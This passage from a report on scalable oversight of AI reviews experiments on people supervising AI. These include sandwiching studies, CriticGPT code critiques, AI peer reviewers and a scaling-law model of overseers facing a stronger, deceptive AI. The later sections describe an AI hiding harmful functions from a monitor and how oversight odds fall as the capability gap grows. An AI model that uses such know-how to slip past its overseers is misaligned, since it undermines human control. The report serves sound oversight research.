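| AI alone, with the best prompting tried | 66% | 67% |
| People using the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and AI were equally good at the exam questions, and together they did much better than either did alone. Participants did this by turning a question they couldn't answer into smaller ones they could check. Some asked the AI for a quotation from the story that contained the answer, then looked it up. Others asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the AI contradicted itself.

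The test was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tricks worked. They also became overconfident. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer reached its maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

Each group had five members, but the researchers excluded one person from each group's results for scoring too high. Without AI, these two scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions, well above the others' averages with AI. Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule out cheating, but thought the two were unusually talented at trivia and speed-reading. If so, finding the right person, which required a test, improved accuracy more than giving everyone else an assistant.

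### AI critics

Another approach is for an AI to point out possible faults and a person to judge them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw an AI's criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code.

OpenAI researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years of Python experience, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each example. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that OpenAI had trained to criticize code, also reviewed it.

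Both AI models caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did, but they also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. They raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT but more than contractors working unaided. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

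The contractors did worse partly because they wrote shorter reviews and did not always know the Python library that the code used. Better-chosen reviewers might have narrowed the gap, and McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely have beaten the AI. But contractors had tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss, so the choice of bugs did not favor the AI.

People and AI did far better together than apart in the sandwiching experiment, but *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teamwork probably helps most when the two are about equally good and know different things. When the AI is much more skilled, a person who edits its comments can remove false alarms but may also delete a correct warning they don't understand, much as the physicists at first marked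 correct answers wrong.

These results come from models that are now outdated. CriticGPT reviewed only short pieces of code, and OpenAI later wrote that it wasn't suitable for practical deployment. Its successor, which reviews pull requests inside the company, can search the whole codebase and run the code. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. OpenAI's reviewer is arguably a counterexample, since CriticGPT shaped its design.

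More recent AI critics can match experts at some kinds of review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, some made by the papers' original human reviewers and some by AI. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so the human reviewers might have scored higher if they too had been limited to their best points.

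The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human and often didn't know a subfield's conventions. Two AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person might, even when each AI is individually better.

The scientists spent 469 hours judging the critics, or nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, if an AI made four comments on each of the shop's 300 daily changes, engineers would need 190 hours a day to judge them all.

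### How much does a skill gap matter?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how quickly oversight fails as the AI pulls ahead. They treated it as a contest, with one AI as the overseer and another trying to get something past it, and rated both with the Elo system used in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

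An overseer with the same rating as the AI has a 50% chance of winning. That chance falls to 24% if the overseer is rated 200 points lower, and to 9% if the gap is 400 points.

These ratings measure skill at the particular contest. In the model, that skill changes with general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, extra ability makes no difference, just as being slightly cleverer doesn't help a reviewer who can't read the programming language. Above the minimum, skill rises steadily with ability. Eventually it levels off, because the overseer already plays as well as the task allows. How fast skill rises in the middle stage varies between tasks and can differ between the overseer and the AI being supervised.

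In the contest closest to code review that Engels and colleagues studied, one AI hid a harmful function in a Python program and another looked for it. They estimated that an overseer 400 points behind in general ability would succeed 10% of the time under the best arrangement they considered. For a debate, in which the overseer judges between two AIs arguing opposite sides of a question, they estimated 52%. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost no advantage. How people set up the task can therefore matter as much as who does the checking.

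Those arrangements could be chains, in which an overseer checks a slightly stronger AI, which then checks a stronger one. A company where people check an AI reviewer that checks an AI programmer is similar. Every check has to succeed, so a chain helps only when checking is a good deal easier than deceiving. Suppose the AI is 400 points ahead, general ability counts equally for both sides, and the task favors neither. Direct oversight then succeeds 9% of the time. With an intermediate AI halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the task gives overseers a 400-point advantage, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain 58%.

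In the model, a company that chooses an overseer 200 points behind the AI instead of 400 raises the chance of success from 9% to 24%, but that gain disappears if the AI improves by another 200 points. These numbers may not apply to people, since all the overseers were AI models. The AI they faced was also trying to deceive them, unlike an AI that makes an honest mistake, such as misunderstanding time zones.

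### What carries over from code

The biggest difference between code and much other AI output is that people can run code. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail but struggled to notice the others.

Checking can be automated further in mathematics, where a program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. The overseer then needs only to confirm that the theorem as written is the one intended. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, sometimes when prompted by people with no formal mathematical training.

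Many other kinds of work can't be tested in seconds the way code can. If a medical diagnosis or a business plan is bad, people may find out years later or never. There is also no good equivalent of staged release for a decision a company can make only once. In these areas, more depends on the overseer's judgment, so skill may matter more than it does in code review, though it is also harder to measure.

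A hospital or research group could test its overseers the way experimenters test code reviewers, by mixing known errors into the AI's work and seeing who catches them. This would identify good overseers better than job titles do, and it might also keep them alert. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice with the tasks could also explain that improvement. Any alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

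It may also help if overseers form their own view before seeing the AI's. Bowman and colleagues cite research in which people working with AI did worse if they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves. A radiologist can rate an image before seeing the AI's suggestion. A code reviewer can't write every change themselves, but can work out the right results for a few difficult cases before reading the AI's code.

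Evidence from code review is least useful for AI that deliberately hides what it has done. Nearly all the defects in the review studies were honest mistakes or faults planted by researchers, and a reviewer who is good at finding those may not be good at finding sabotage. In the experiment with harmful functions, more capable models were better at writing functions that worked, but no better at hiding them from the overseer. Engels and colleagues add that many of these functions would have been obvious to a person. A company could test its own reviewers the same way by having an AI hide a harmless fault in a change that will never go live and recording who finds it.
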